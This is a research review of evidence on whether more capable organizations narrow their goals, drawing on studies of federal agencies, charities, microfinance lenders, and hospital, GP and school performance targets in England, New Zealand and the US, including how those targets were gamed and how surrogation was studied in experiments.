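There is little evidence for some scholars' suspicion that size makes the goals of whole agencies vaguer. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, developed the measures that Lee later used. Goal ambiguity is how much room a stated goal leaves for different views of what would meet it. Chun and Rainey found that several forms of it were related to an agency's age, its funding sources, the competing demands on it, the complexity of its work and whether it was a regulator. Lee reports that they found no significant relationship between any form of goal ambiguity and size, measured by number of employees. Lee's own models gave the same result.

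One of their measures was the number of long-term goals and annual targets that an agency reported under a 1993 law on government performance. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether large agencies pursue fewer goals, and there was no sign that they did.

There was no clear sign that they pursued more goals either, but the studies could have missed a modest effect. With 115 agencies, even a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only slightly more than half the time. Both studies also controlled for the number of interest groups an agency faced, and agencies facing more groups had more goals. If growth adds goals because larger agencies have more groups to satisfy, as Cyert and March's work on coalitions implies, this control removes part of the effect of growth.

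Agencies that attracted more outside attention had more goals, and attention predicted the number of goals better than size did. Lee measured attention by counting each agency's political appointees, the official reports on its work, and its appearances in presidential documents, the *Congressional Record*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The link with attention from Congress was weaker where a board ran the agency or its head served a fixed term, which suggests that some of the extra goals came from politicians.

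Jung's dissertation also compared 97 agencies. The share of objectives that lacked targets had almost no correlation with an agency's number of employees or budget size, but it had a correlation of 0.29 with the number of programs. Agencies with more programs were also more likely to list the same objective as both annual and long-term without explaining the difference (a correlation of 0.44).

This helps explain why size seemed to make goals clearer among programs but not among agencies. An agency can be large because it runs one huge program or because it runs many small ones. In Jung's data, the Social Security Administration, one of the biggest federal agencies by budget, had two programs, while the Small Business Administration, which is much smaller, had eight. Across the 97 agencies, budget size and the number of programs were almost unrelated.

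A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. One agency spends $1 billion on a single training program with ten objectives, eight of which have targets. Another spends $1 billion on five $200 million programs, each with ten objectives, six of which have targets. The larger program has clearer goals than the smaller ones, consistent with Jung's finding. But the agencies have the same total budget, so budget can't explain why 20 percent of objectives lack targets at the first agency and 40 percent at the second.

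A later article, *Navigating a rough terrain of public management* (Jung, 2013), seems to contradict this. It found that agencies with larger budgets met their goals less fully, partly because their targets and timelines were vaguer. But in the dissertation, which also covered 97 agencies, the correlations between budget size and these two kinds of vagueness were only 0.02 and −0.07. The effect in the article therefore probably depends on which other characteristics Jung held constant. The article also found that goal attainment first rose and then fell as the number of employees increased, so the relationship between size and goal attainment differed depending on whether size was measured by budget or by employees.

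Goal attainment is also an imperfect sign of capability, because a program can score higher by setting a lower target. In the dissertation, Jung calculated it by dividing what a program achieved by its target. A service that aimed to grade farm products with 90 percent accuracy and reached 88 percent scored 0.98. An agency that aimed for 70 percent and reached 77 percent would have scored 1.1, although its grading would have been less accurate.

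We also can't assume that a large organization is a capable one. Walker and coauthors found that the size of public organizations had no direct linear relationship with their performance, though they allowed that size might still change how other factors affect performance. If they are right, researchers who compare agencies by number of employees learn about size, but very little about how capable organizations choose their goals.

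### What better-managed firms count as a target

The best-known evidence on how well firms are managed comes from the World Management Survey, which grew out of work by the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen in the 2000s. Interviewers telephone managers, ask open questions about 18 practices and score each answer from one to five. Several of the practices concern targets, including how clear and demanding they are and whether they connect each employee's work to the firm's aims. Larger firms tend to score higher overall.

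One of the practices scored is the balance between different kinds of target. A firm gets the lowest score if its goals are purely financial or operational, and the highest if it combines financial goals with nonfinancial ones that its senior managers take seriously. The scores may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that large firms narrow their goals to what they can count.

A high score therefore indicates more targets and, to some extent, more varied ones. The score has the same limitation as OMB's grades, because the survey's designers had already decided that good managers use targets. A firm that ran well on trust and long training, like one of Ouchi's clans, might score poorly. Nonfinancial targets can also be as narrow as financial ones. A training company that adds a customer satisfaction score to its profit target may still spend less time with the trainees who need the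 most help.

### Michels's theory on 683 wikis

Most studies of agencies and firms compare different organizations. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) is a rare study that followed the same organizations as they grew. It tested Michels's theory on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that let volunteers set up public websites on any subject. Capability here means size, measured by the number of contributors. Shaw and Hill had a record of every edit from Wikia's founding in 2004 until April 2010.

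Shaw and Hill found that power became more concentrated as wikis grew. When the number of registered contributors rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator fell by about a fifth. Existing administrators did more of the administrative work and undid more of the edits made by experienced members, even after accounting for how much those members were editing. These are average effects, and some wikis stayed much more democratic than others.

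Michels predicted a change in goals as well as in who held power. When administrators undid experienced members' edits, Shaw and Hill treated this as a sign of that change, reasoning that leaders were imposing their own interests. But an administrator might undo an edit for other reasons. For example, to keep a wiki about a television series a reliable guide, an administrator might delete an experienced member's long theory about how the story will end. That administrator is restricting a colleague but may also be protecting the wiki's original purpose.

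The study therefore supports Michels on the concentration of power, but it does not show whether the wikis' goals changed. A direct test would need evidence of those goals, such as the range of subjects each wiki covered over time, or the balance between writing new articles and raising the article count with very short ones. The edit records could probably supply both.

### Charities that run themselves like businesses

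Scholars of charities have worried about mission drift for decades, and many have blamed professional management. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025) reviews this research. Capability here means management capacity, including strategic plans, trained managers and tools for measuring performance.

Meyer takes the older evidence from two systematic reviews, a 2016 review led by Florentine Maier, which Meyer coauthored, and a 2019 review led by Ben Suykens. Both reported mixed effects. Professional management could make services more efficient and accountable, but it also often led charities to standardize their services, concentrate on measurable outputs and serve people who are easy to help ahead of those with complex needs ("creaming"). Charities did less to speak up for their clients or to involve members and volunteers. We would expect this shift of effort if capability causes narrowing, but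 most of the evidence came from case studies, many of them American.

Four larger studies, published between 2018 and 2024, gave professional management a better report:

- In the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers followed 200 randomly chosen nonprofits from 2005 to 2015. Those with a strategic plan at the start were less likely to become insolvent, but they responded less to the needs of their communities.
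- Among 521 Swiss nonprofits, those that managed more strategically reported better performance and less mission drift. Internal management routines made no difference, and pressure from funders and other powerful outsiders went with more drift.
- Among 403 nonprofits in Flanders, those that used more management tools did more of everything the researchers asked about, including advocacy and community building. Commercial income made no difference.
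- Among 593 nonprofits in Vienna, those with more professional management also did more advocacy and community building. Those that gave members and clients more say did more community building but delivered less in the way of services.

Meyer explains the Swiss result by arguing that people can be faithful to a mission only once it is clearly stated, and that managers usually state it when they plan strategy. This is plausible, but it also suggests how the survey could miss drift. Suppose the training agency's director writes a new strategy in which the mission is "to connect people with employers quickly". In a survey the next year, the director could honestly report no drift because the agency's work now matches its mission, though the machinist who came for help two years earlier might disagree.

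This problem affects the Bay Area study less because it recorded the plans ten years before the final outcomes. Its findings are also the least favorable to management. The planners kept their organizations alive but made them somewhat less responsive, which is close to what Michels described.

### Which charities choose the easy cases

In *More Easy to Serve Inc*, Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025) surveyed nonprofit leaders in Belgium, Sweden and the United States about one specific kind of drift. Leaders rated how much they agreed that their organization sometimes "prioritizes easy-to-reach individuals over individuals with more complex demands". The main analysis covered 935 organizations, and about 20 percent of leaders agreed at least slightly.

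The survey distinguishes several things that critics tend to group together as "becoming business-like". On the nine-point scale of agreement:

- Organizations that faced more competition for money reported more creaming. The score rose by 0.13 points for each step on a competition scale that ran from 3 to 12, so the most competitive setting added a little over one point.
- Those with more commercial income also reported more creaming, by 0.01 points for each additional percent of income. An organization that earned all its income commercially would therefore score about one point higher than one that earned none.
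- Those that used more management tools reported slightly less creaming. The tools included benchmarking, key performance indicators and pay for performance.
- The level of professional staffing made no clear difference, and nor did the extent to which governments controlled their output.

These results fit the view that rewards matter more than capability. A well-staffed charity with secure funding would have little reason to avoid difficult clients, while one that had to compete for every contract would have more reason, however good its managers were. The finding that government control of output made no difference fits this view less well. Suykens and colleagues suggest that the design of a contract may matter more than the amount of control. A government can check the output of two charities equally closely but withhold payment for missed targets from only one of them.

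These findings call for caution because all the factors together explained only about 11 percent of the variation in reported creaming, and fewer than one in five of the organizations the researchers contacted completed the survey. The result for management tools was weak, and in one version of the analysis it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Leaders who use such tools may also define creaming differently. Suykens and colleagues describe earlier research on Canadian charities that used business planning to serve more people without hiring more staff. The charities decided to offer standard services to easy clients and refer complicated cases elsewhere. Their leaders might have called this specialization and answered "disagree" on the survey.

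### Growing lenders and the size of their loans

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities with a mission to reduce poverty, and some became profitable companies, so they seem a good place to look for drift away from that mission. Researchers usually measure drift by the average size of a lender's loans, on the assumption that poorer people borrow less, and by the share of its borrowers who are women.

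In an influential 2007 paper, the economists Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. The measure of capability in this comparison is size. They found that larger lenders tended to serve better-off customers. The pattern was clearest among lenders to individuals and weaker among lenders to groups whose members were responsible for one another's debts.

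A lender that chose better-off customers from the start may have grown faster because of that choice, so the comparison also fits the idea that narrow goals come before growth. Following lenders over time gives a different impression. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied 11 years of data from many countries and reported in 2010 that the average loan had not grown in the industry as a whole, and that lenders had not moved toward city customers or individual loans.

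Mersland and Strøm did find that loans tended to be larger where lenders made more profit per customer and where their costs were higher. The finding about costs suggests that skill at controlling costs can help a lender keep to its mission. A loan officer takes about as long to arrange a $100 loan as a $1,000 one. If the officer's time and travel cost $30 per loan, the lender has to recover 30 percent of the small loan but only 3 percent of the large one. A lender that cuts this cost to $10 can afford to keep its poorest customers.

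However, average loan size is a doubtful measure of drift. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz pointed out in 2011 that it can rise for two reasons other than the lender abandoning the poor. One is that many lenders start each customer with a small loan and offer a larger one after she repays. Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers with loans of $100. Three years later, 600 of them have stayed and now borrow $300 each, and 400 equally poor people have joined with loans of $100. The average has more than doubled, to $220, although the lender still serves the same kind of people.

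A lender may also take on richer customers to pay for its work with poorer ones. If it keeps its original 1,000 customers and adds 100 shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each, the average loan rises from $100 to $182. The poorer customers lose nothing, and the profit from the shopkeepers might pay for a new branch in a remote village.

The measure can also miss drift, for example if a lender replaces farm laborers with office clerks who want loans of the same size. The share of women has a similar weakness, since a wealthy woman counts for as much as a poor one. A better approach is to find out who the borrowers are. According to Suykens and colleagues, Sangwan and Nayak (2022) did this in India and found that lenders favored people who were wealthier, younger and not in farming because they seemed more likely to repay. This does not show that the preference strengthens as a lender grows.

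### A test that could settle the question

None of these studies can distinguish among the four accounts of how capability relates to narrowing, but their weaknesses suggest how to design a study that could. A national government might, for example, run it on several hundred local job-training agencies over 10 or 15 years.

Before the study began, the researchers would list each agency's purposes from its charter, so that a director could not hide drift by rewriting the mission. Each year they would record how many of those purposes received money, how many had numerical targets, and what share of staff time went to work that no funder measured. They would also interview former trainees and people the agency had turned away, because records of staff time don't show whether counseling helped.

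Researchers would need to measure size, spare resources and management capacity separately, without counting the use of targets as evidence of management capacity. They could record how long vacancies stay open, for example, or how often trainees' files go missing. For US federal agencies, they might be able to use estimates by Krause and coauthors, who combined many sources to estimate how well an agency functions internally, as distinct from its resources and its results. The 2,479 estimates cover 135 departments and agencies, or about 18 for each. Researchers would first have to check whether having measurable goals raises an agency's score in any of the underlying sources.

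The government would then change capability and rewards independently. It could choose half the agencies at random and give them free help from management consultants. Bloom and several colleagues did this with textile firms in India, where the help raised productivity by about 17 percent in the first year, so management capacity is something that experimenters can change. Within each half, the government would pay some agencies a fixed grant and others a fee for each placement. The accounts make different predictions:

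| Account | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Capability causes narrowing | Agencies that get help cut counseling, even if they receive a fixed grant |
| Growth widens or blurs goals | Agencies that grow start to fund more purposes |
| Rewards matter more than capability | Agencies paid per placement cut counseling by the same amount with or without help |
| Narrow goals make organizations capable | Agencies that began with fewer purposes grow faster afterward |

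The results might not match any one row. If the help led agencies to cut counseling only where the government paid for placements, capability would matter because it makes people better at responding to rewards. This would be a serious warning for funders, and comparing large and small organizations under a single payment scheme could not reveal it.

Consultants don't merge agencies or take purposes away from them. To test the predictions about growth and narrow goals, the government would also have to merge some agencies and take a purpose away from others, ideally choosing them at random.

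Such a study would have to be large. If the share of staff time that goes to counseling varies between agencies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 280 agencies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. If they also measured the share beforehand, and it was fairly stable from year to year, about 145 would be enough. To detect a five-point difference in how agencies with and without help respond to payment, they would need four times as many, or nearly 600. The whole US federal government, with the 115 agencies in Lee's study, is too small.

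Researchers could do a cheaper version with existing records. Federal agencies have published performance plans since the late 1990s, and personnel files show how many people each agency employed and in what jobs. By matching these year by year with the estimates from Krause and coauthors, researchers could see whether agencies usually became more capable before or after their goals narrowed. They still could not rule out that a new law or president had caused both changes.

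## What happens to unmeasured work when targets arrive

Governments have run rough versions of part of the experiment described above. They have imposed targets on some organizations and not others, or on all of them from a known date, so researchers can compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the targets. The best comparisons come from hospitals, family doctors and schools. These comparisons mostly test the third account, because the reward changed suddenly while the organizations stayed much as they were. A few also give some evidence on whether capable organizations respond differently.

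### Hospital waiting lists in England and Scotland

Long waits for nonemergency treatment had troubled Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for decades. In 2000 the English government announced maximum waits that would fall from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. It published each hospital's results. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs, while managers of good ones got more freedom. Academics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, which took charge of its own health policy in 1999, kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish waits for each hospital or punish managers in the same way.

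Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used records from 1997 to 2004 and subtracted the changes in hospital waits and admissions in Scotland from those in England. If both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference is the effect of the English policy. The average wait fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more nonemergency patients.

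Contrary to critics' expectations, hospitals did not appear to achieve this by neglecting other work. Propper and colleagues found no drop in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were sending patients home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell in England relative to Scotland. They fell by 2.1 percentage points among heart attack patients, from an average of about 16 percent.

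A target for nonemergency waits gives a hospital no obvious way to save heart attack patients, so the heart attack result probably reflects some other improvement in English care at the time. That improvement could have concealed some harm from the target. A second comparison, limited to English hospitals, partly addresses this concern. Death rates were no higher in hospitals where more patients were about to exceed the maximum wait.

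That comparison did reveal some manipulation of the lists. Hospitals could suspend patients, for example because they were not medically ready, or remove them, and neither group counted toward the target. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, removed 14 more and suspended eight more. Some of these changes were surely legitimate, since a hospital should remove people who have died or gone elsewhere. But as Propper and colleagues acknowledge, their quality measures cover only treated patients. Those measures would miss any harm to patients whom hospitals removed and never treated.

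Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe another kind of harm that death rates could not show. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, which is probably an undercount.

The comparison with Scotland also stops in March 2004, when the English limit was nine months. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics, a research organization, reports that the limit fell to 18 weeks in 2008. Stricter limits could have given hospitals more reason to neglect other work, but the comparison cannot show whether they did.

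### Four hours in the emergency department

Another English target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) studied all 155 hospital trusts in England, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. They looked for gaming and for reduced effort on work that the target did not cover. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of the harmful effects that others had predicted.

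Bevan and Hood described several ways hospitals gamed emergency waiting-time targets. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a related target of giving patients a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 percent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had.

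These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood relied on inspections and inquiries, which can show that gaming happened but not how common it was, and nobody audited the figures systematically. In the studies they cite, the share of organizations that gamed a target ranged from 7 to 33 percent. Spot checks at 41 trusts found three that had deliberately misreported their waiting lists, and a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. If one trust in 14 games a target, an average across 155 trusts may barely change. Kelman and Friedman's results are therefore better evidence against widespread damage than against gaming by a minority.

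Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied visits from April 2011 to March 2013 and found both gaming and a large benefit. By then, a hospital that missed the target for the week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average visit. A graph of waiting times had a huge spike at the four-hour deadline. Every English hospital was subject to the target, so the study had no comparison group. Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the waits of patients who left well before or well after the deadline, and treated deviations from the curve as the effect of the target.

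For patients whom the target affected, waits fell by 19 minutes. Doctors ordered slightly more tests and admitted about 12 percent more patients to wards, where the extra patients received little treatment. Doctors seem to have admitted them to meet the target, and these admissions were the main reason costs rose by about 5 percent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. The reduction shrank to 3 percent after a year, but the policy still cost only about $43,000 for each year of life it saved.

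Gruber and colleagues then asked whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. Among patients with more serious conditions, waiting times and deaths fell more than among other patients, but admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much as at other times. Both results suggest that the shorter waits saved the lives. The target did not cover survival, but survival improved because it depended on waiting time, which the target did cover. Economists' multitask models allow for this when work on one task also helps with another.

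The estimate is valid only if doctors hurried a fairly random selection of late patients. Patients' ages and the share who came by ambulance fit this assumption, although doctors were slightly more likely to hurry women. The estimate also covers only emergency patients, so we can't tell from it whether patients elsewhere in the hospital received less attention.

### Paying family doctors for some kinds of care

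A British pay scheme for family doctors allows a more direct comparison, because it rewarded some kinds of care but not others in the same practice. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, began in April 2004. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it originally had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 percent of practices' income. The practices are typically small and owned by their doctors, so they resemble the six-person training agency more than the statewide one.

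Practices earned points for clinical care, organization, extra services and patients' experience. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply* reports that a point was worth £75 to an average practice in the first year and £125 in the second. The clinical part alone offered up to 550 points, or £68,750 in the second year. Practices with more patients, or more sick patients, could earn more.

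Doctors could exclude patients from an indicator if they thought the care was unsuitable for them. In 2005, they excluded 13 percent of patients from the flu vaccination indicator. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* reports that the scheme did not pay more for care expected to do more good. So even within the rewarded work, doctors had little financial reason to put the most valuable care first.

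*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) tracked 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities in 148 English practices. It extended the trends from before the incentive scheme and compared them with what doctors did afterward. In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. The unrewarded activities kept to their earlier trend at first, but had fallen below it by the third year.

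Ho and colleagues later combined results from several studies. The table gives the median gap, in percentage points, between the recorded quality of care and the quality expected from earlier trends.

| Kind of care | Number of indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 83 (72 after three years) | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 19 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Never rewarded: simple checks | 9 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
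| Never rewarded: treatments and vaccinations | 10 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The figures for unrewarded care come from a single study and appear to cover the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues followed, so they do not independently confirm the earlier result. But they help show where the loss occurred, because simple checks, such as taking blood pressure, fell behind while treatment barely changed. Doctors may have kept treating these patients much as before while checking them less often, or merely recording fewer of the checks. Ho and colleagues point out that changes in care are hard to tell from changes in record keeping.

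Although the unrewarded activities fell below their projected trend, quality improved substantially for all the activities between 2001 and 2007. This is partly why *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* calls the harm "small detrimental effects". The trend may also have been too optimistic. Every practice could join the scheme at once, so there was no control group, as Doran and colleagues acknowledged in a reply to critics. If progress would have slowed by 2007 anyway, unrewarded care would look neglected even if doctors had given it as much attention as ever.

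### Test scores in Chicago and Texas

In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low in reading and math, and putting schools with very low scores on probation. In a 2005 article, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, the economist Brian Jacob compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with results in other large midwestern school districts. Reading and math scores rose sharply. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no such consequences, rose less, and Jacob concluded that teachers had moved effort away from those subjects.

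Some of the gains in reading and math were doubtful. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that had no consequences for them or their schools. Jacob looked at individual questions and found that the gains seemed to come from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder on it. Schools also placed more children in special education, which could keep those children's scores out of the school's results.

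The choice of measure can also decide which pupils get help. If a school's rating depends on the share of pupils who pass, and the passing mark is 50, raising one child's score from 48 to 52 improves the rating but raising another's from 20 to 40 does not. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach tested whether schools respond to this incentive in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared Chicago fifth graders who took a state test in 2002, after a new federal law had attached consequences to it, with fifth graders who had taken it in 2001. They matched the two groups on third-grade scores.

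Pupils in the middle did better than their predecessors, while those in roughly the bottom fifth gained little or nothing. Neal and Schanzenbach found a similar pattern after Chicago's own reform in 1996. The weakest pupils' scores in the tested subjects were recorded too, but schools were judged on how many pupils passed, so they got no credit for helping a pupil who still failed. A measure can therefore narrow which pupils a school focuses on within a subject, as well as which subjects it focuses on.

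Test scores matter mainly as a sign of what happens to pupils later. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming and three coauthors, follows Texas high school students from the 1990s into their mid-twenties. Texas rated schools largely by the share of students who passed its tests, and it raised the required passing rate over time. The pressure on a given school therefore changed from year to year, so Deming and his coauthors could compare its students across years.

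Schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their students' test scores. Those students, including the weak ones, were later more likely to go to college and finish a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. Under the same rating system, schools trying to reach a higher rating produced no such benefit overall, and their low-scoring students later did worse in education and earnings. These schools seem to have responded partly by classifying weak students as having special needs so that their scores would not count.

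### Do more capable organizations game more?

Few researchers have compared more and less capable organizations under the same target. Capability here means management capacity and resources, including spare beds and staff.

Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, asked what motivates an organization to cheat, and used exemptions from Texas's school tests as a sign of cheating. Exemptions are hard to use for questions about capability because a district's resources can affect them for reasons other than cheating. A poor district may exempt more pupils because more of them have disabilities or are still learning English, while a rich district may exempt more because it employs psychologists who can document a disability. Researchers would need to rule out these explanations before treating a link between exemptions and resources, in either direction, as evidence about cheating.

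In 2009 New Zealand told its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) compared four hospitals using time records and 68 interviews. They looked for a spike in departures just before the deadline and for patients who supposedly left within 15 minutes. They also checked the last digit of the recorded times. Among patients with stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have stayed exactly 360. At Hospital 2, the share reached 24 percent in 2011.

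| Hospital | Spending on the target per visit, 2009–12 | Patients within six hours, late 2012 | Strongest sign of gaming, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.44 | 94.9% | Very high |
| 2 | $15.14 | 96.2% | Moderate |
| 3 | $17.42 | 84.8% | Moderate |
| 4 | $32.32 | 97.8% | Very high |

Of the two hospitals with the most gaming, one had the least money for meeting the target and the other had the most. At Hospital 1, a small hospital whose chief executive pressed emergency staff hard, staff moved patients into ward corridors or recorded them as having left when they were still there. Hospital 4 opened a larger emergency department in 2011, with a short-stay unit where it could send patients before their six hours ran out. When family doctors referred people straight to that unit, the hospital also counted them as emergency patients with very short stays.

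By 2012, 24 percent of Hospital 4's emergency patients had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes. These very short recorded stays did little to raise the hospital's score. If 97.8 percent of all patients met the target, about 97 percent would still have met it with that group excluded. Sending patients to the short-stay unit probably raised the score more, but the time records do not show which of those moves had a good medical reason.

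Overall, gaming increased as hospitals gained places to put patients, although Hospital 1 did a lot of it without them. English data from Gruber and colleagues support this on a much larger scale, because hospitals made more placeholder admissions when their wards had room. Spare resources can therefore make gaming easier as well as pay for unmeasured work.

The evidence on whether struggling organizations game targets more is mixed. In England, hospitals with more patients about to exceed the waiting limit removed and suspended more of them from the waiting list. In New Zealand, hospitals gamed more as they got closer to the target, probably because changing a few records can raise a hospital from 94 to 95 percent but does little for one at 60 percent. The Texas schools that harmed their weakest students were also trying to move up from an acceptable rating. However, test scores depend heavily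 on pupils' backgrounds, so those schools were not necessarily better run than the ones that improved.

Management also affected gaming, but a simple score for management capacity would not capture how. Tenbensel and colleagues attributed the high levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives. Hospital 3, where leaders applied less pressure and some clinicians refused to falsify records, gamed less and missed the target. Similarly, *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of elementary schools in the US state of Georgia, found that large cheating scandals tended to arise when decisions to break the rules moved to higher levels of the school bureaucracy. Presumably, leaders who can coordinate everyone's work can also coordinate cheating.

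A good score on a target is a poor way to identify capable organizations, because gaming can also produce one. In England, several hospitals that did best on the four-hour A&E target treated many of their patients in the last ten minutes of the four hours, according to *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es*, an analysis by the health service trade publication HSJ. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' official star ratings and the quality of their critical care for adults.

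These studies suggest more clearly that capability changes how organizations game targets than that it changes how much they game them. There is fairly direct evidence that unrewarded work fell behind in small family practices, so narrowing does not require a large organization. But nobody seems to have compared unmeasured work in a large sample of well-run and badly run organizations under the same target, which is the comparison most needed to test the first account.

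### How often other work suffered

In nearly all these cases the measured result improved, at least for a while. The clearest harm to other work was in schools. Chicago teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies, and low-scoring students lost out in Texas schools trying to earn a higher rating. Among family doctors, the loss was small and depends partly on how one projects the earlier trend. For the two English hospital targets, the main comparisons showed no general loss, although some hospitals gamed both targets and at least one clinic did serious harm. The unmeasured work often kept improving, but more slowly than the measured work or its own earlier trend.

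These studies may still understate the losses, because researchers can study neglected work only if someone recorded it. Deaths, blood pressure checks and science scores leave records, but a nurse's decision to skip a long conversation with a frightened patient usually does not. A similar study of the training agency could count counseling sessions but would probably miss a caseworker who had stopped listening during them.

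Unmeasured work held up best when the changes that improved measured work also helped it. Faster emergency care met the target and kept people alive. By contrast, new and follow-up eye appointments competed for the same clinic hours, so the hospital could see more new patients by making follow-up patients wait.

It also helped when organizations had plenty of room for honest improvement and the means to achieve it. English hospitals received extra money along with their waiting-list targets and knew years ahead that the limits would tighten, so they could reorganize instead of looking for quick fixes. Propper and colleagues suggest that staff may also have worked harder because nearly everyone agreed that long waits were a problem. Family doctors improved most on the rewarded care they had been doing least well. In New Zealand, the benefits to patients came in the first 18 months, before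 gaming intensified. Once hospitals had made the easier improvements, they were still under pressure to raise the number, and it was easier to change when the clock stopped than to make further changes to how they worked.

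## Whether the goal itself changes or only the behaviour

A nurse who records a patient as having left the emergency department after three hours and 59 minutes may care about that patient as much as she ever did, or she may have come to think that good care means a visit of under four hours. The hospital's figures would be the same in both cases. A government that regrets the target could reverse a change in her behaviour alone by dropping the target, but it might find a change in her idea of good care much harder to reverse.

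Suppose the training agency's placement rate rises from 60 to 75 percent after the state starts paying for placements. This could happen in three ways:

- Caseworkers respond to the pay. They still think lasting work and dignity matter most, but the agency needs the money, so they spend their afternoons telephoning employers.
- Caseworkers surrogate. They now treat the placement rate as success itself, and would be puzzled to hear that the agency had failed someone it placed by day 90.
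- The agency decouples its reports from its work. Caseworkers counsel people much as before, while the head office counts two-day trial jobs as placements.

If the state then switched to a fixed grant, the results should differ:

| What lay behind the higher rate | Placements after the switch | Counseling after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff responded to pay | Fall | Recovers |
| Staff took the measure for the goal | Stay high | Stays low |
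| Reports had little to do with the work | Fall in the reports only | Barely changes, because it never fell |

These predictions are useful but not conclusive. Counseling might stay low because the caseworkers who were good at it have left, or because nobody has rewritten the admissions rules. In the second case, the narrower goal would survive in the agency's policies even if no employee believed in it. Placements might also fall below their original level, because people who once did something willingly do less of it after someone has paid them for it and then stopped. Economists call this crowding out.

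### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have done most of the experimental work on surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects it. People were more likely to act as though a measure were the objective when their pay depended on a single measure of that objective than when it depended on several. The explanation draws on a psychological theory that people often replace a hard question, such as "Are our customers satisfied?", with an easier one, such as "What was the survey score?" It is harder to mistake any one score for satisfaction when there are several.

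Using several measures of one goal is different from giving people several goals, which stopped improvement in simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal. The training agency could pay for work at 90 days, work at two years and wages, which all measure one aim. If Choi and colleagues are right, that would help caseworkers remember that the aim is lasting work, but it would do nothing for dignity.

The same three researchers then tested whether involving managers in strategy reduces surrogation. In *Strategy selection, surrogation and strategic performance measurement* (2013), they found that people who chose the strategy surrogated less, but deliberating about it without choosing made no difference. They concluded that taking part in the choice appeared both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" can only mean compared with other kinds of involvement, since their earlier experiments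 had found that adding measures also reduced surrogation.

The finding suggests one way size could matter. Six caseworkers can all help choose their agency's strategy. In an agency with 900, a few dozen people might choose it and the rest would hear about it at a briefing, which is closer to the condition that didn't help. But this is an inference, because the experiments compared individuals, not large and small organizations.

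In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) randomly assigned eighty online workers to a culture that stressed either control or flexibility, and to either fixed or performance-based pay. The workers read a short business case and made decisions as if they were managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more, while culture made no clear difference.

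Both results are less informative than they look. With about 40 people on each side of a comparison, the study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation around 40 percent of the time, and reading about a culture is a weak substitute for working in one. The result for pay has a different problem, which is that participants on performance pay might have followed the measure for the money even if they understood that it was not the objective. Everyone received $2.50, and they could earn up to $9.00 in total depending on their decisions and their group. To separate surrogation from a response to pay, researchers need to observe a decision in which following the measure earns nothing.

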